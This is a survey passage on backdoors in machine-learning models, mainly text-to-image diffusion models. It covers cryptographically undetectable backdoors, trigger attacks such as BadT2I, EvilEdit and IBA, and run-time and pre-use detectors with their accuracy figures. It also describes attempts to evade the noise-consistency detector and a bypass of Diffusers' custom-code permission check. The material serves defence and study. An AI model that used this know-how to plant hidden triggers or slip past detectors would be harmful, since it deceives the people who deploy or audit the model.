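Better statistical tests cannot detect every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved, under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test, even one that has all the weights and the training data. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

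Their example is a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The model has one hidden layer and decides by the sign of

Σ_i w_i cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i))

The input x describes the customer. An honest company draws the vectors g_i from a normal distribution and then trains only the weights w_i. The dishonest company draws the g_i from a slightly different distribution that depends on a secret vector k. Adding k to any input changes each product g_i·x by almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Since cos(2π(v + ½)) = −cos(2πv), every term changes sign and the decision flips. Anyone who knows k can turn a refusal into an approval with a small change to the application.

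To notice the backdoor, the bank would have to tell the altered vectors from ordinary random ones. This problem is called Continuous Learning With Errors, and an efficient solution would also solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) whose difficulty cryptographers already rely on. Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Its security depends instead on the assumption that it is hard to find a faint sparse pattern in random data.

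Both models are much simpler than a diffusion model, and Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They left open whether the backdoor could survive in an ordinary network, where training would change the random vectors. According to Khilar's summary, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) extended the result to pretrained image-recognition networks, and Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) constructed backdoors in some deep networks that no one could detect, even with unlimited computing power.

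The main reply is that these attackers construct the weights, or the random numbers behind them, whereas most known attackers train a model on poisoned data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who can act only through the labels of training examples cannot achieve the same kind of secrecy. If a training procedure uses some number of labelled examples to produce a model that responds only to triggered inputs, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and use the new model to test for the trigger. The defender can therefore learn any rule that an attacker can plant this way.

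Kaneko illustrated this with four language models and sequences of 16 numbers. In the easy version, the trigger was a large number at one secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's copies with 85 to 93 per cent. In the hard version, the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights. The attacker's models memorised many of the training examples, but neither they nor the defender's copies did better than chance on new ones.

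The theorem is less reassuring for someone who has just downloaded a model, because it concerns reconstructing the trigger rule from examples, and that person has no triggered examples. It does not guarantee that a test of the weights will detect the backdoor. A publisher is also not limited to poisoning data. EvilEdit shows that writing weights directly into an image model is practical, although it does not use cryptography to hide the backdoor.

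### When the weights are a good guide

The claim that backdoors are easy to see in the weights holds under four conditions.

The inspector needs a trusted base model, because subtracting the base removes everything the two models share, including any backdoor already in the base. An adapter trained honestly on a backdoored base would look clean, because its file contains no trace of the backdoor.

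The inspector also needs clean fine-tuned models for comparison, and these should be trained the way honest people train theirs. In one of Khilar's tests, an early version of the detector flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms. For image adapters, the comparison set should include many that teach a model to link a rare word to a single subject, because these are the clean adapters most similar to a backdoor.

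The inspector must know the model's architecture and training method, and the calibration must cover both. Lelle's threshold for adapters of rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. An inspector can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and use a separate threshold for each rank, but someone has to train the adapters needed to set each threshold.

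Finally, detection is reliable only if the attacker does not optimise against the test, because an attacker who knows its statistic can evade it. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker does not try to evade detection, and Pitzalis and colleagues did not test an attacker who does, so their scores apply only to attackers who ignore the detector.

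## Detecting triggered prompts while the model runs

A company that runs a text-to-image model as a service can check for triggers as prompts arrive. Detectors that examine the weights have to find a backdoor while it is inactive, and they often miss attacks unlike those they were trained on. A triggered prompt activates the backdoor, which changes the finished image and, during generation, some of the attention maps, activations or noise predictions. An input-level detector calculates a score from one of these signals and rejects the prompt if the score is too far from those of ordinary prompts. Tests on the starting noise don't help here, because a word trigger doesn't alter the noise.

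### Images that stay too alike

UFID needs less access than most detectors, only the prompts and the finished images. Guan, Hu and colleagues, in *UFID*, a paper at the AAAI conference of 2025, designed it for people who use a model through someone else's service. It works as follows:

1. Make several copies of the prompt and add a different random phrase to each, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer".
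2. Generate an image from each version.
3. Turn the images into vectors with an image encoder such as CLIP, and calculate the cosine similarity of every pair.
4. Combine the similarities into one score, the graph density, and reject the prompt if the score is too high.

UFID adds phrases to a prompt and checks how much the picture changes. With an ordinary prompt, the added phrases lead to clearly different pictures. If a trigger makes the model produce one fixed picture, the phrases change almost nothing. The defender uses a small set of clean prompts to set the threshold for flagging a prompt. Guan and colleagues report an average AUROC of about 0.9 in their own tests on models that take a prompt. For models that don't, UFID adds weak noise to the starting noise instead of a phrase, and the average AUROC was close to 1.0.

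Guan and colleagues also prove that clean images stay more varied than backdoored ones after such a disturbance. However, the proof assumes that they were more varied to begin with, which is true of a fixed target image but not of many other targets. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BlackMirror*, measured the similarity that UFID relies on for several backdoors:

| Backdoor | Clean prompts | Triggered prompts |
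|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, fixed picture | 0.817 | 0.945 |
| Rickrolling, hidden prompt | 0.799 | 0.931 |
| BadT2I, added patch | 0.748 | 0.767 |
| BadT2I, cat instead of dog | 0.748 | 0.757 |
| Rickrolling, black-and-white style | 0.799 | 0.806 |

The first two backdoors take over the whole image, so the user's words and the added phrases have little effect on it. With the other three, most of the picture still follows the prompt. The model draws a cat beside Iron Man in one image and a cat beside a dishwasher in the next, and these differ about as much as two pictures of a dog would. Because ordinary prompts also vary, no threshold can reliably separate 0.757 from 0.748.

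### Comparing the picture with the request

BlackMirror, which Li and colleagues presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, also uses only prompts and images, but it looks for mismatches between them. A language model lists the objects in the prompt. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, lists the objects in the image several times, and the program keeps those that appear in at least half of the lists. If the prompt is "a dog in the snow" and the image shows a cat in the snow, the snow matches, the cat is new and the dog is missing.

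Clean models also add things nobody requested, such as a tree in the background, so the program checks whether the mismatch persists. It removes some of the matching objects from the prompt, here the snow, generates five new images and asks the vision-language model whether each one contains a cat. With p_i for the probability of "yes" for image i, the score of a new object is

s = (1/N) Σ_i p_i, with N = 5

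For a missing object, 1 − p_i replaces p_i. The program takes the highest score among the mismatches and rejects the prompt if it exceeds 0.999. A prompt therefore passes even if four images have a probability of 1 and the fifth has 0.99, because the average is 0.998. The program also checks in a similar way for patches and styles that the prompt did not mention, so the defender has to know which types of backdoor to look for, though not which one is present.

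BlackMirror needs no clean prompts for calibration, but Li and colleagues chose its threshold by comparing five values on backdoored models.

BlackMirror was tested on eight backdoors in Stable Diffusion v1.5, each with 100 clean prompts and 100 that contained the trigger. On average, it caught 95 per cent of the triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the clean ones, compared with 80 and 49 per cent for UFID. UFID did better on the backdoor that produces a fixed picture, where it raised no false alarms and BlackMirror flagged 28 per cent of clean prompts. Without its second stage, BlackMirror flagged 93 per cent of clean prompts. The paper's text puts the false-alarm rate for backdoors that replace objects below 5 per cent, but its table lists 14 per cent for BadT2I and 10 per cent for EvilEdit.

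The way Li and colleagues labelled the test images may favour their method. Since triggers sometimes fail, they counted a triggered prompt as an attack only if a vision-language model detected the target in the image. The detector performs almost the same check, so the test could exclude attacks that such a model has trouble recognising.

Each check requires generating five extra images. An operator could afford this for a sample of requests or for complaints, but checking every request would make the service about six times as expensive to run.

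### Attention maps that resemble one another

A defender who has the model's weights can inspect its attention maps while it generates an image. In a normal run, the maps for different words cover different parts of the image. Zhongqi Wang and colleagues, who presented the detector T2IShield at ECCV 2024, found that a trigger can make the other words' maps resemble its own. They called this the assimilation phenomenon.

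T2IShield has two tests for triggered prompts, which are summarised in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*. FTT uses a norm to measure how far the attention maps have contracted towards one shared pattern, and compares the result with a threshold. CDA classifies the prompt by the maps' covariance matrix, which describes how they vary together. Both tests need the maps from a complete run of the model, usually 50 steps. T2IShield's thresholds are also a practical weakness. According to *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, its reported accuracy assumes that the defender knows the type of backdoor when setting them.

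Assimilation is strongest when the trigger controls the whole picture. If the trigger only turns a dog on a beach into a cat, the words for the beach and the sky still need their own attention maps.

*Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, from April 2026, describes a more active test called SET. Instead of watching a normal run, the program disturbs the attention and measures how the model reacts. It multiplies the attention scores by a factor λ before the softmax:

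R(λ) = softmax(λ QKᵀ/√d) V

With λ = 1 this is ordinary cross-attention. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their weights are then 0.73 and 0.27. With λ = 7 the weights become 0.999 and 0.001, so the first token gets nearly all the weight. With λ = 0.2 they are nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.45. The program sets λ to 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20, and calculates the mean squared error between R(λ) and R(1) for selected layers in the first five denoising steps.

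A small network maps this list of errors to a point in a low-dimensional space. Li and colleagues train the network on 1,000 clean prompts so that nearly all of their points lie within a small sphere, whose radius is also learned. A prompt counts as triggered if its point falls outside the sphere. If every factor needs its own run, the test takes 30 evaluations of the denoising network, fewer than generating one ordinary image takes.

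The evidence for SET is experimental. The paper does include a theorem that the average reactions to clean and triggered prompts differ when the scaling factor λ is close to 1, but the theorem assumes that the two groups have different sensitivities to scaling, which is the main point in question. The experiments also use factors far from 1.

SET had an average AUROC of 0.951 across five attacks, compared with 0.860 for the best other method. One of the attacks, IBA, dates from 2025 and uses sentence structure as its trigger rather than any particular word. SET had an AUROC of 0.929 on IBA, compared with 0.783 for the runner-up, but its accuracy was only 65 per cent on a test where guessing gives 50. SET usually gave triggered prompts higher scores than clean ones, but the learned radius was in the wrong place to separate them.

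SET's accuracy also depends heavily on its settings. With 800 clean prompts instead of 1,000, the average AUROC fell from 0.951 to 0.618, and with 1,200 it fell to 0.445, worse than guessing. Measuring three denoising steps instead of five gave 0.420, and measuring seven gave 0.683. Li and colleagues suggest that too few clean prompts describe normal behaviour poorly and too many make the normal region too large, but that doesn't explain why 1,500 prompts did better than 1,200. SET is meant for people who have no triggered examples, and without those they could not tell whether 1,000 was the right number for a different model.

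### Neurons that react to one word

NaviT2I, which Zhai and colleagues presented at the ICCV conference in 2025, looks for a single word with too much influence. (Zhai also led the work on BadT2I.) The program replaces one word at a time with a blank token, leaving out common words such as "a" and "on", and measures how much the activations throughout the denoising network change. It then divides this change by the change in the text encoder's output:

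V_k = δ(c, c_k) / D(c, c_k)

Here c is the prompt and c_k is the same prompt without its kth word. The term δ is the change in activations, averaged within each layer and summed over layers, and D is the distance between the two prompts' text encodings. Dividing δ by D accounts for the word's meaning, because removing an ordinary word such as "elephant" also changes the picture a lot. A trigger has a high ratio because it changes the activations more than its meaning would explain.

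The prompt's score is the highest V_k divided by the average of the values that remain after the program removes the top quarter. If six words have values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0, the top quarter consists of 1.2 and 4.0, the rest average 1.0, and the score is 4. The defender scores some clean prompts and sets the threshold at their mean score plus 1.2 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, about 12 per cent of clean prompts exceed it. In BlackMirror's tests, NaviT2I flagged 9 per cent of clean prompts on average, and a service using it would refuse those harmless requests.

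NaviT2I is fast because it runs only the first denoising step. Zhai and colleagues justify this with a theorem that the prompt affects the noise prediction mainly while the array is still very noisy. They also tested this by switching between a triggered and a clean prompt during a single run. The finished image followed whichever prompt came first, even if the second one controlled more of the steps.

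A caption in MS-COCO, the collection of captioned photographs that most of these tests use, has about six words worth blanking out, so the program runs the denoising network about seven times. On the same graphics card, one check took 1.2 seconds with NaviT2I, 7.4 to 7.5 seconds with T2IShield and 33 seconds with UFID, which must generate four complete images.

Across eight backdoors, NaviT2I had an average AUROC of 0.963, compared with 0.780 for the better version of T2IShield and 0.693 for UFID. NaviT2I's lowest score was 0.855, on EvilEdit. Blanking out one word also works against multi-word triggers, because attackers usually train the backdoor to activate only on the complete phrase.

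Whole-image and partial backdoors also differ in the activations they produce. Zhai and colleagues removed ordinary words from triggered prompts and observed how the activations changed. For Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, the activations hardly changed, because the trigger alone determined the result. For BadT2I and EvilEdit, the ordinary words still affected the activations.

Zhai and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by using the style of the King James Bible as a trigger, which has no particular word to blank out. The backdoor worked in only 28.5 per cent of triggered prompts and also activated in 16.3 per cent of clean ones, so they concluded that the denoising network learns such triggers poorly. IBA avoids this difficulty by changing the text encoder instead. In the tests of *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, NaviT2I had an AUROC of 0.549 on IBA, close to chance.

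### Jumps in the noise prediction

An auditor without the weights cannot blank out words and read activations, but may be able to obtain the noise predictions that the model makes anyway. Wang and colleagues, in *Backdoor Sentinel*, use these logs for a detector called TNC-Detect, first released in February 2026. (TNC stands for temporal noise consistency.) For a prompt c, they calculate the mean squared error between the noise predictions at neighbouring timesteps:

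TNC_t(c) = MSE(ε̂_t(c), ε̂_{t−1}(c))

In an ordinary run, each prediction resembles the one before. When a trigger steers the picture towards the attacker's target, the prediction can change abruptly for a few steps, which raises TNC_t.

How large a rise is suspicious depends on the timestep, because ordinary runs vary more at the beginning than later on. The provider supplies logs for 500 clean prompts, from which the auditor calculates the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of TNC_t. The threshold at each timestep is

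τ_t = μ_t + k_t σ_t

k_t = 2.5 + 3.5 · (σ_max − σ_t)/(σ_max − σ_min)

where σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest standard deviations in the monitored period. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Suppose the standard deviations range from 0.001 to 0.005. At a timestep where σ_t is 0.003, k_t is 4.25, so with a mean of 0.010 the threshold is about 0.023. Where clean runs vary most, k_t is 2.5, and where they vary least, it is 6.

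The detector rejects a prompt if TNC_t exceeds the threshold at any timestep from 50 down to 20 in a 50-step run. The varying k_t is meant to limit false alarms across these 31 comparisons. With a fixed threshold of three standard deviations, about 4 per cent of clean prompts would trigger a false alarm if the 31 values were independent and normally distributed. Wang and colleagues found that their varying threshold was more accurate on average than any fixed one they tried.

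The test adds almost no computation, since the service makes these predictions anyway. Wang and colleagues report an average of 8.3 steps per check. That average must depend on stopping at the first alarm, because a clean prompt has to pass all 31 comparisons.

They compared the methods on five backdoors in Stable Diffusion v1.4, with 500 clean and 500 triggered prompts for each. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score 50:

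| Method | BadT2I, invisible character | BadT2I, sentence | EvilEdit | VillanDiffusion | Personalisation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield (FTT) | 51.6 | 49.6 | 51.0 | 63.7 | 53.1 | 53.8 |
| T2IShield (CDA) | 50.9 | 51.1 | 49.1 | 72.4 | 59.1 | 56.5 |
| UFID | 50.9 | 58.9 | 54.2 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 64.5 |
| NaviT2I | 91.4 | 74.5 | 63.4 | 93.9 | 52.7 | 75.1 |
| TNC-Detect | 93.8 | 91.2 | 74.4 | 96.2 | 74.9 | 86.1 |

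Every detection method did best on VillanDiffusion, the only one of the five attacks whose target is a whole image. Its trigger replaces everything the user asked for, so the generated images vary little, the other words in the prompt have little effect, and the noise predictions differ greatly from their usual values.

The two BadT2I backdoors add a patch that covers only a small part of the picture, but TNC-Detect still caught them well, so detection doesn't depend only on the size of the change. The patch is unrelated to the scene around it, so the model has to interrupt an otherwise natural picture to draw it. EvilEdit makes the cross-attention layers treat "beautiful dog" almost as the original model treated "zebra". The model then draws a zebra much as it would if the prompt had asked for one, and an ordinary picture of a zebra contains nothing abnormal. The picture doesn't match the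 prompt, however, which may be why BlackMirror did comparatively well on EvilEdit, catching 86 per cent of its triggered prompts.

The low EvilEdit score may partly reflect failures of the attack rather than of the detector. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the trigger "beautiful dog" produced a zebra only 46.8 per cent of the time. If the detection test included the failed attempts, a detector that caught every successful attack and raised no false alarms would have scored 73.4 per cent, about the same as TNC-Detect. Zhai and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only prompts whose trigger worked.

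The test may also have been too easy because none of the clean prompts for EvilEdit mentioned dogs, while all the triggered ones did. The result does not measure how often TNC-Detect would reject a clean prompt that mentions a dog. Zhai and colleagues used prompts about cats for both groups, which is a better control.

Checking only the first step works poorly on the personalisation backdoor that turns a dog into a particular dog toy. Wang and colleagues found that this backdoor caused only small disturbances early on and larger ones in the middle of the run or later. NaviT2I scored 52.7 per cent on it, compared with 95.6 per cent in the NaviT2I paper on a different personalisation backdoor, which draws a chow chow instead of a car.

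### Evading the noise test

An attacker who knows about TNC-Detect could try to keep the noise predictions smooth. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty on TNC_t to the attacker's training. Detection became less accurate as they increased the penalty, but the images became much worse, with or without the trigger, so users would have had reason to reject the model.

They also tried to make a BadT2I backdoor act only after the monitored period. The backdoor never worked when they trained the trigger on timesteps 0 to 400 of 1,000, which come last in generation, after the model has settled the picture's content and is refining details. It always worked when they used timesteps 400 to 1,000 instead, but the detector was then about 94 per cent accurate. This evidence covers only a backdoor that adds a patch, and a target made of fine details, such as a texture or a faint mark, might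 behave differently.

Ordinary use can reduce the detector's accuracy more easily, because many services let users choose the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the picture follows the prompt. Changing the scale alters the size of the noise predictions. Accuracy fell sharply when the clean logs came from a different scale, so the provider needs separate clean logs for each scale it allows. Changing the sampler or the number of steps made little difference, with accuracy between 91 and 97 per cent in tests on the two BadT2I backdoors.

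Detection was harder on newer models. On SDXL, accuracy averaged 78.5 per cent overall and was 66.4 per cent for EvilEdit. Stable Diffusion 3 predicts a direction of movement instead of the noise, so Wang and colleagues compared successive arrays x_t. Their accuracy was 76.7 and 85.4 per cent on the two BadT2I backdoors, while NaviT2I's was close to chance.

The logs also help with repair because they show when the backdoor acts. Wang and colleagues take one prompt that the detector has flagged, have a language model write 100 longer versions of it, and train the backdoored model to follow a clean model's images at the suspicious timesteps. The provider doesn't have to know which words are the trigger, but it needs another model that responds normally to the flagged prompt, which it can check by looking at a few images. After 50 training updates, or about three minutes, the average attack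 success rate over four backdoors fell from 85 to 1.5 per cent.

### Learning what a normal run looks like

Each detector above looks for one kind of symptom. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) instead trains a network to predict how a normal run continues, and treats a large prediction error as a warning. The method, NDDL, summarises the model's state at each step as a list of numbers, r_t, which describe the attention maps, the array in progress and the noise prediction. For example, they measure how concentrated the attention is and how much the noise prediction has changed since the previous step.

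The network learns from clean prompts to predict r_{t+1} from r_t. (This paper counts the steps upwards.) For a new prompt, the error at each step is

E_t = (1/d) ‖r_{t+1} − r̂_{t+1}‖²

where r̂_{t+1} is the prediction and d the number of values in the list. The program averages the error over windows of five steps and takes the highest average as the score. An average over the whole run would dilute a short disturbance, and a single step would be too noisy. The threshold is the mean score of separate clean prompts plus a multiple of their standard deviation.

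If the network's own error is at most η_t and the backdoor shifts the next state by δ_t, then a clean run has an error of at most η_t and a triggered run has an error of at least ‖δ_t‖ − η_t. The triggered run is certain to have the larger error only if ‖δ_t‖ > 2η_t, and a subtle backdoor may shift the state by less than that.

NDDL needs access to the model's weights. It is also slower than NaviT2I because it worked best on steps 16 to 30 of 50, and the model has to reach those steps first.

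Li and colleagues tested it on some of the newest attacks, with 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts each. These included MasqLoRA, the backdoored adapter with the trigger "cool car", and STEBA, a 2026 method for planting backdoors with less computation. STEDF is a detector from the same paper as STEBA. The table gives accuracy in per cent on Stable Diffusion v1.5:

| Method | BadT2I | EvilEdit | MasqLoRA | Rickrolling | STEBA |
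|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 71.5 | 62.5 | 68.1 | 62.0 | 52.7 |
| T2IShield | 84.8 | 85.3 | 81.3 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| NaviT2I | 96.3 | 94.8 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 79.8 |
| STEDF | 99.3 | 98.0 | 97.5 | 96.2 | 89.3 |
| NDDL | 99.0 | 98.5 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 96.8 |

On SDXL, NDDL's accuracy was between 97.2 and 98.7 per cent, but STEDF was slightly more accurate on EvilEdit, as it was on BadT2I in the table. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PixArt-α use transformers instead of a U-Net. NDDL's accuracy was 91.2 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 92.3 per cent on PixArt-α, compared with 83.8 and 85.5 per cent for NaviT2I.

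The signals worked much better together than separately. On BadT2I, NDDL was 99 per cent accurate with all three, but only 63.5 per cent with the attention maps alone and 58.7 per cent with the noise predictions alone. The 58.7 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with TNC-Detect, which scored over 90 per cent on BadT2I from noise predictions. NDDL's description of the noise includes the size of the change between neighbouring steps, which is essentially what TNC-Detect measures.

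After NDDL flags a prompt, it can also locate the trigger. It replaces each word in turn with several words that carry little meaning, such as "the" or "some", and looks for a large drop in the score. It identified the whole trigger in 98.8 per cent of prompts with a one-token trigger and 89.2 per cent of those with a sentence as the trigger. An operator who knows the trigger can block it and search for other requests that used it.

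### The same detector in different papers

In each of these comparisons, the paper's own method has the best average, although BlackMirror leads only over other methods that use only prompts and images. Several papers test the same older methods, so readers can check whether the results agree. Each column below shows one paper's results, labelled with the method it introduced. The figures are accuracy in per cent, and ranges cover the two versions of T2IShield.

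| Detector and attack | NaviT2I | TNC-Detect | SET | NDDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID on BadT2I | 47.1 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 71.5 |
| UFID on EvilEdit | 47.2 | 54.2 | 51.8 | 62.5 |
| T2IShield on BadT2I | 50.0–53.4 | 50.9–51.6 | 64.4–97.0 | 84.8 |
| T2IShield on EvilEdit | 49.3–50.8 | 49.1–51.0 | 42.4–49.7 | 85.3 |
| NaviT2I on BadT2I | 91.4 | 91.4 | 93.1 | 96.3 |
| NaviT2I on EvilEdit | 71.7 | 63.4 | 61.2 | 94.8 |

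The first three papers report mostly similar scores, except for T2IShield on BadT2I. The older methods score much higher in the NDDL paper, especially on EvilEdit, where T2IShield goes from about chance level to 85 per cent. One possible reason is that the NDDL paper took its prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts written by Stable Diffusion users, while the others used captions from MS-COCO. The attacks may also have worked more reliably, or the clean and triggered prompts may have differed in more than the trigger. NDDL scored 98.5 per cent on EvilEdit in a test that was easier for every detector, so its lead over TNC-Detect, which scored 74.4 per cent, is probably much smaller than 24 points.

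All four later papers also test NaviT2I. On EvilEdit, the BlackMirror paper reports that NaviT2I catches 62 per cent of triggered prompts and flags 18 per cent of clean ones, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 72 per cent. Four of the five papers therefore put NaviT2I's accuracy on this attack between 61 and 72 per cent, while the NDDL paper puts it near 95. Of the five papers, only the one that introduced BlackMirror tests it, and the same is true of SET, TNC-Detect and NDDL.

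## Checking a model before using it

Run-time detectors protect services that already use a model. A user deciding whether to install a model should first check the file's origin, the code that comes with it, and how its weights differ from those of the declared base model. None of these checks requires running the model. Behavioural tests should come last because they require loading the model and take the most computation.

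The table shows what three kinds of inspector can do. The auditor here examines a company's image service and has no copy of the weights.

| Check | Downloader | Hosting platform | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin and integrity | compares the file with the publisher's original | knows the account's history and sees every new version | asks the company for its records |
| Loading code | updates the software and isolates the first run | scans each upload for programs | relies on the company |
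| Comparison with the base | can do it for one model | can also compare with thousands of other adapters | cannot do it |
| Behaviour | tries prompts and related phrases | tests a sample of uploads | sends prompts and may obtain logs |

Model-sharing sites are in the best position to check for backdoors, because they can check a file once for everyone who downloads it. But Lyu and colleagues observe that these sites generally have no dedicated backdoor audit for adapters.

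### Origin and integrity

A downloader can first use a checksum to confirm that the file is the one the publisher released. A checksum is a short string calculated from the whole file. Changing a single weight changes the checksum, so a match with the publisher's value shows that nobody altered the file on the way. A match doesn't show that the file is safe, because a dishonest publisher can list the correct checksum of a backdoored model.

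The checksum should come from somewhere other than the page that hosts the file, since an intruder who can replace one can probably replace both. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes an intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 that began with a malicious dataset and spread to several internal clusters. The company found no evidence that anyone had modified public models. Users with checksums from before the intrusion could have checked this for their own models.

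A publisher can also replace a file after someone has inspected it. Software that always fetches the latest version will then install weights that nobody has checked. Zaban and Shani advise users to pin a revision, which means requesting a specific version by its identifier.

### Code that runs while a model loads

A downloaded model can harm its user even if its weights are clean, because the repository may contain programs as well as weights. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running diffusion models, has about seven million downloads a month. Some models need their own code, which the library is supposed to run only after the user gives permission.

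Zaban and Shani, of the security company Zafran, found ways around this safeguard and published them on 27 July 2026. The library checked for custom code while downloading a model but loaded the code in a later step, so code that reached the later step by another route escaped the check. For example, the library fetched the configuration and the remaining files in separate requests, and someone could change the repository between them. Another researcher found that loading a model from a local folder skipped the download step and therefore the check. According to OSV's *Diffusers*, an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, code could run even if the user had left permission off, which is the default.

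Version 0.38.0, released in spring 2026, moved the check to the point where the code loads. Users of older versions should update before they open a stranger's model. They can also limit the damage from undiscovered flaws by loading the model on an isolated machine with no stored passwords and restricted internet access. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* quotes Jeremy Powell, security chief at Sumo Logic, who recommends similar measures: controlling outgoing traffic, separating networks and handling credentials carefully.

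No test of weights or images would detect malicious code, which can copy files or steal credentials before the model generates an image. The check for such code therefore has to come before the first run.

### What public adapters disclose

The inspector then compares the model with its base model. For an adapter, the inspector needs to know which base model it belongs to and how the publisher trained the adapter.

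For *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute collected the descriptions and file records of 63,288 image adapters from one large platform. The amount of detail in the file records depended mainly on the software used to train the adapter. For 21 per cent of the adapters, the software had recorded details including the learning rate, the image dataset and how often the trigger words appeared. Another program, used for 45 per cent, recorded only the base model, the length of training and a single trigger word. The remaining records varied.

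The researchers could identify the base model's family for 98 per cent of the adapters. Of these, 68.7 per cent were for FLUX, 18.5 per cent for SDXL and only 4.0 per cent for Stable Diffusion v1.5. Much of the evidence about detectors therefore comes from models that few of these adapters use, because most experiments on word triggers use Stable Diffusion v1.4 or v1.5. The adapters also varied in rank. Slightly less than half of those with a known rank had rank 16, so a platform whose detector needs a separate threshold for each rank would have to calibrate several thresholds.

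Among the 13,224 adapters with detailed records, 1.9 per cent had a rare trigger word that appeared with only a minority of the training images, and 1.6 per cent used regularisation (extra training on ordinary images). Only 22 adapters, or 0.2 per cent, combined a rare trigger word with regularisation.

These 22 adapters do not necessarily contain backdoors, because the researchers did not report testing them for hidden behaviour and both features have ordinary uses. The researchers counted "sks" as a rare trigger word, though it is a common choice for personalised adapters. Someone who teaches a model to draw their own dog may also add pictures of other dogs so that the model can still draw those.

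The count could also miss real backdoors. It covers only the fifth of adapters that have a detailed record, and an attacker can delete or falsify that record. It would also miss an adapter like MasqLoRA, because the trigger, "cool car", is made of ordinary words.

The records help an inspector decide which parts of an adapter to check. Publishers had trained the text encoder in 49.5 per cent of the adapters with detailed records, so a scanner that reads only the denoising network would miss part of about half of these adapters.

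### Looking for a named subject

A platform sometimes needs to check whether a fine-tuned model has learned to draw a particular subject, such as a celebrity who has complained or a character under copyright. *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) calls this task concept auditing. Trying prompts is unreliable because the auditor may not know the right words. Most of the 100,200 Civitai adapters in the paper's survey listed no trigger words.

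Their method, PAIA, needs a few example pictures of the subject instead of the right prompt. It adds known noise ε to each picture and has both the suspect model and its base predict that noise. The score at timestep t is

C_t = ‖ε_suspect(z_t, p) − ε‖² − ‖ε_base(z_t, p) − ε‖²

Here z_t is the noisy picture in latent form and p is a caption written by another program. A model that has learned the subject should predict the noise better than its base model. If the squared errors on a picture of Pikachu are 0.24 for the suspect model and 0.30 for the base, C_t is −0.06. On a picture of some other character, the errors might be 0.31 and 0.30, so C_t is +0.01.

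The caption may be the wrong one, and it matters most at the noisy timesteps. For the noisier half of the timesteps, PAIA therefore restores the base model's cross-attention weights in the suspect model, which reduces the influence of the text. For the other half, it uses all the altered weights. An outlier detector learns which scores are normal from at least 100 pictures of unrelated subjects. If the example pictures have clearly different scores, the auditor concludes that the model has learned the subject.

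On adapters trained for the experiment, PAIA was right 92 per cent of the time for both celebrities and cartoon characters. The best method that searched for prompts was right 75 per cent of the time for celebrities and 77 per cent for cartoon characters. When the trigger word had nothing to do with the subject, PAIA's accuracy was 94 per cent for celebrities and 92 per cent for cartoon characters. On 690 adapters from Civitai, it was between 92.7 and 96.9 per cent, depending on the category. Checking the first subject with ten pictures took about eight minutes, and each further subject took less than a minute.

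Judging by the precision and recall that Yuan and colleagues report for the Civitai adapters, PAIA wrongly matched between 3 and 8 per cent of unrelated pictures or subjects. At that rate, a platform that checked each upload against a list of 100 names would get several false matches for a typical harmless adapter. Many of the errors involved closely related subjects, such as characters from the same film.

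The main limitation for finding backdoors is that the auditor has to name the target. Yuan and colleagues also assume that publishers don't try to evade the audit. They use unrelated trigger words to imitate a simple backdoor, but do not describe any additional training to hide the subject when the trigger is absent.

The formula suggests that PAIA would also have difficulty detecting EvilEdit. EvilEdit changes only cross-attention weights, so for the noisier half of the timesteps PAIA would compare the base model with itself, and C_t would be exactly zero. The other half might reveal little, because the base model could already draw a zebra before the attacker made "beautiful cat" produce one. Concept auditing is better suited to finding a subject that the base model did not know.

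### Comparing related phrases

Lyu and colleagues propose comparing related phrases, such as "car" and "cool car", which doesn't require guessing the target. If the phrases' similarity was 0.90 in the base model, for example, a fall to 0.87 with the adapter loaded would be unremarkable, but a fall to 0.30 would be a reason to generate some images with the prompt "cool car".

Attackers probably prefer common words to obscure ones, so a search for triggers can concentrate on common words used with the adapter's main subject. Testing 1,000 adjectives with "car" takes 1,000 comparisons, while testing every ordered pair of different adjectives would take 999,000.

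The inspector also has to choose where to measure the similarity. Comparing the text encoder's output is quick because it requires no images, but it misses EvilEdit and BadT2I, which leave the text encoder unchanged. Lyu and colleagues also saw the sharp drop for "cool car" in the denoising network, so measuring there might catch some attacks on that network too, though they did not test this.

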